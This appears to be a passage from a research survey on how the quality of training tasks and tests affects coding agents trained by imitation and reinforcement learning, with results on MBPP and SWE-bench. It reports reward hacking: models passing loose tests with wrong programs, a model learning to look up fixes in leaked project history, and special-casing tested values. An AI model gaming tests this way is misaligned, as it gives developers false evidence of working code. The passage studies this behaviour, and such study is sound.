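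Another experiment compared training on 7,500 tasks that had passed the audit, some with rewritten descriptions, with training on 7,500 tasks, most of which had failed it. The tasks that had passed gave better scores at all five points of comparison. This fits the result from *Tmax*, where repairing terminal tasks improved training.

### A small effect on short programs

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports a very different result from a similar experiment on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. The researcher fixed the design and the main analysis before collecting the data. One group of models earned rewards by passing MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, and the other by passing about 105 automatically generated replacement tests per problem. Both groups used the same 250 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 400 training steps and five random seeds.

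On problems held back from training, the models trained with the larger test sets scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained with the original tests. The upper bound on the true gap was 0.75 points, half the margin chosen in advance. Yet the models trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. Close to half of the attempts that passed the original tests and failed the new ones were wrong programs, and many of the rest failed because of faults in the new tests.

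The experiment does not show that loose tests are harmless, because training raised scores on held-out problems by only about two or three points in either group. A gap of 0.75 points would be a substantial share of that gain.

The two results are compatible. All the Arctic-SWE tasks had loose tests, and the model gained around ten points from training. In the MBPP study, only 77 of the 250 problems showed any looseness before training. That study has the stronger design, with several seeds and a plan set in advance, but Arctic-SWE is much closer to how developers train coding agents.

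### Whether imitation tolerates more errors

These studies suggest that a poor verifier does less harm in imitation learning than in reinforcement learning, partly because most steps of a wrong trajectory may still be worth copying.

Reinforcement learning can also amplify a flaw, such as a project history that leaks the fix. When Liu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model without removing the history, the share of attempts that looked beyond the starting version rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Tao and colleagues found that their teacher model also looked up fixes in the history, but hiding it only lowered the share of usable trajectories from 31% to 30% in a small test. A student that imitates a fixed set of trajectories gets no extra reward for looking up fixes more often.

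Reinforcement learning does not amplify every flaw in this way. In the MBPP experiment, wrong programs (all those that failed the new tests) made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, which is no clear increase. This may be because searching the history works on almost every task, while a gap in one problem's tests helps only with that problem. Agents that learn a general trick, such as special-casing the tested values, could still use it to exploit gaps in many problems' tests.

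None of these studies used both imitation and reinforcement learning to train models on the same tasks with loose and strict tests, so the contrast between the two methods remains a plausible interpretation of separate experiments. Shen and colleagues expect that verification may become necessary once a model has learned basic skills from unverified trajectories.

### Mixing harvested and synthesized tasks

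Many developers use both kinds of task. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, explains that inserted bugs are easy to produce but differ from the problems users report, so recent projects use them to supplement real tasks rather than replace them.

Tao and colleagues combined 18,409 harvested tasks with 13,710 made by SWE-smith's methods of rewriting functions and altering syntax trees. The two kinds were very different:

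| | Harvested | Synthesized |
|---|---|---|
| Mean files changed by the reference solution | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Mean lines changed | 138 | 19 |
| Passing trajectories in the final data | 5,010 | 9,100 |

The harvested tasks were much larger, but the synthesized ones supplied almost two-thirds of the passing trajectories. For a fixed set of projects, the student's score rose as the researchers added synthesized tasks per project. They conclude that harvested tasks provide most of the benefit and synthesized tasks add to it. Each addition also increased the amount of data, so the experiment can't identify the best ratio of synthesized to harvested tasks.

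Reports on open models describe similar sources at a larger scale. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes mining pull requests and synthesizing bugs to produce about 800,000 tasks in more than nine languages. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports building over a million task environments from code repositories for an intermediate stage of training. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) relies on harvesting for a large part of its software tasks, keeping 30,000 to 60,000 of about 236,000 real commits for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These recipes show what developers chose to use, but they are not controlled tests of the mixture.

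### What a SWE-bench score rewards

A benchmark score reflects what the model learned from the whole dataset, so it can rise even if many of the tasks are faulty. A model trained on SWE-smith trajectories scored 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, though about 7% of the trajectories Rajan checked contained wrong fixes. In Kim and colleagues' synthesized tasks, only 28% to 38% of the stated requirements had a matching test, yet the model improved in every round.

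The choice of benchmark also favors some training tasks over others. SWE-bench Verified consists of Python repairs described in GitHub issues, and SWE-smith and SERA both show an example from it to the model that writes their task descriptions. Yang and colleagues expected tasks made by undoing pull requests to be the best training data because they most resemble SWE-bench. Zhu and colleagues expected practice at resolving issues to raise the SWE-bench score, and it did, but training on their mixed tasks gave the highest score on a benchmark of writing tests.

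Training on particular projects has a similar effect. Django supplies 231 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. After training on 8,000 SERA trajectories from Django, a student model solved 52.2% of these tasks, compared with 45.6% after training on 10,000 trajectories from many projects. That difference alone would raise the total score by three points.

Results on a second benchmark can reveal such effects. Liu and colleagues switched from unchanged R2E-Gym tasks to their audited mixture of three datasets, and also changed some training settings. With these changes, their smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 62.0% to 65.0%. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro stayed at 38.3%, and its score on the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro fell from 60.5% to 59.7%. The researchers had also used SWE-bench Verified to decide which version of the model to keep, which may account for some of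 the gain on SWE-bench Verified.
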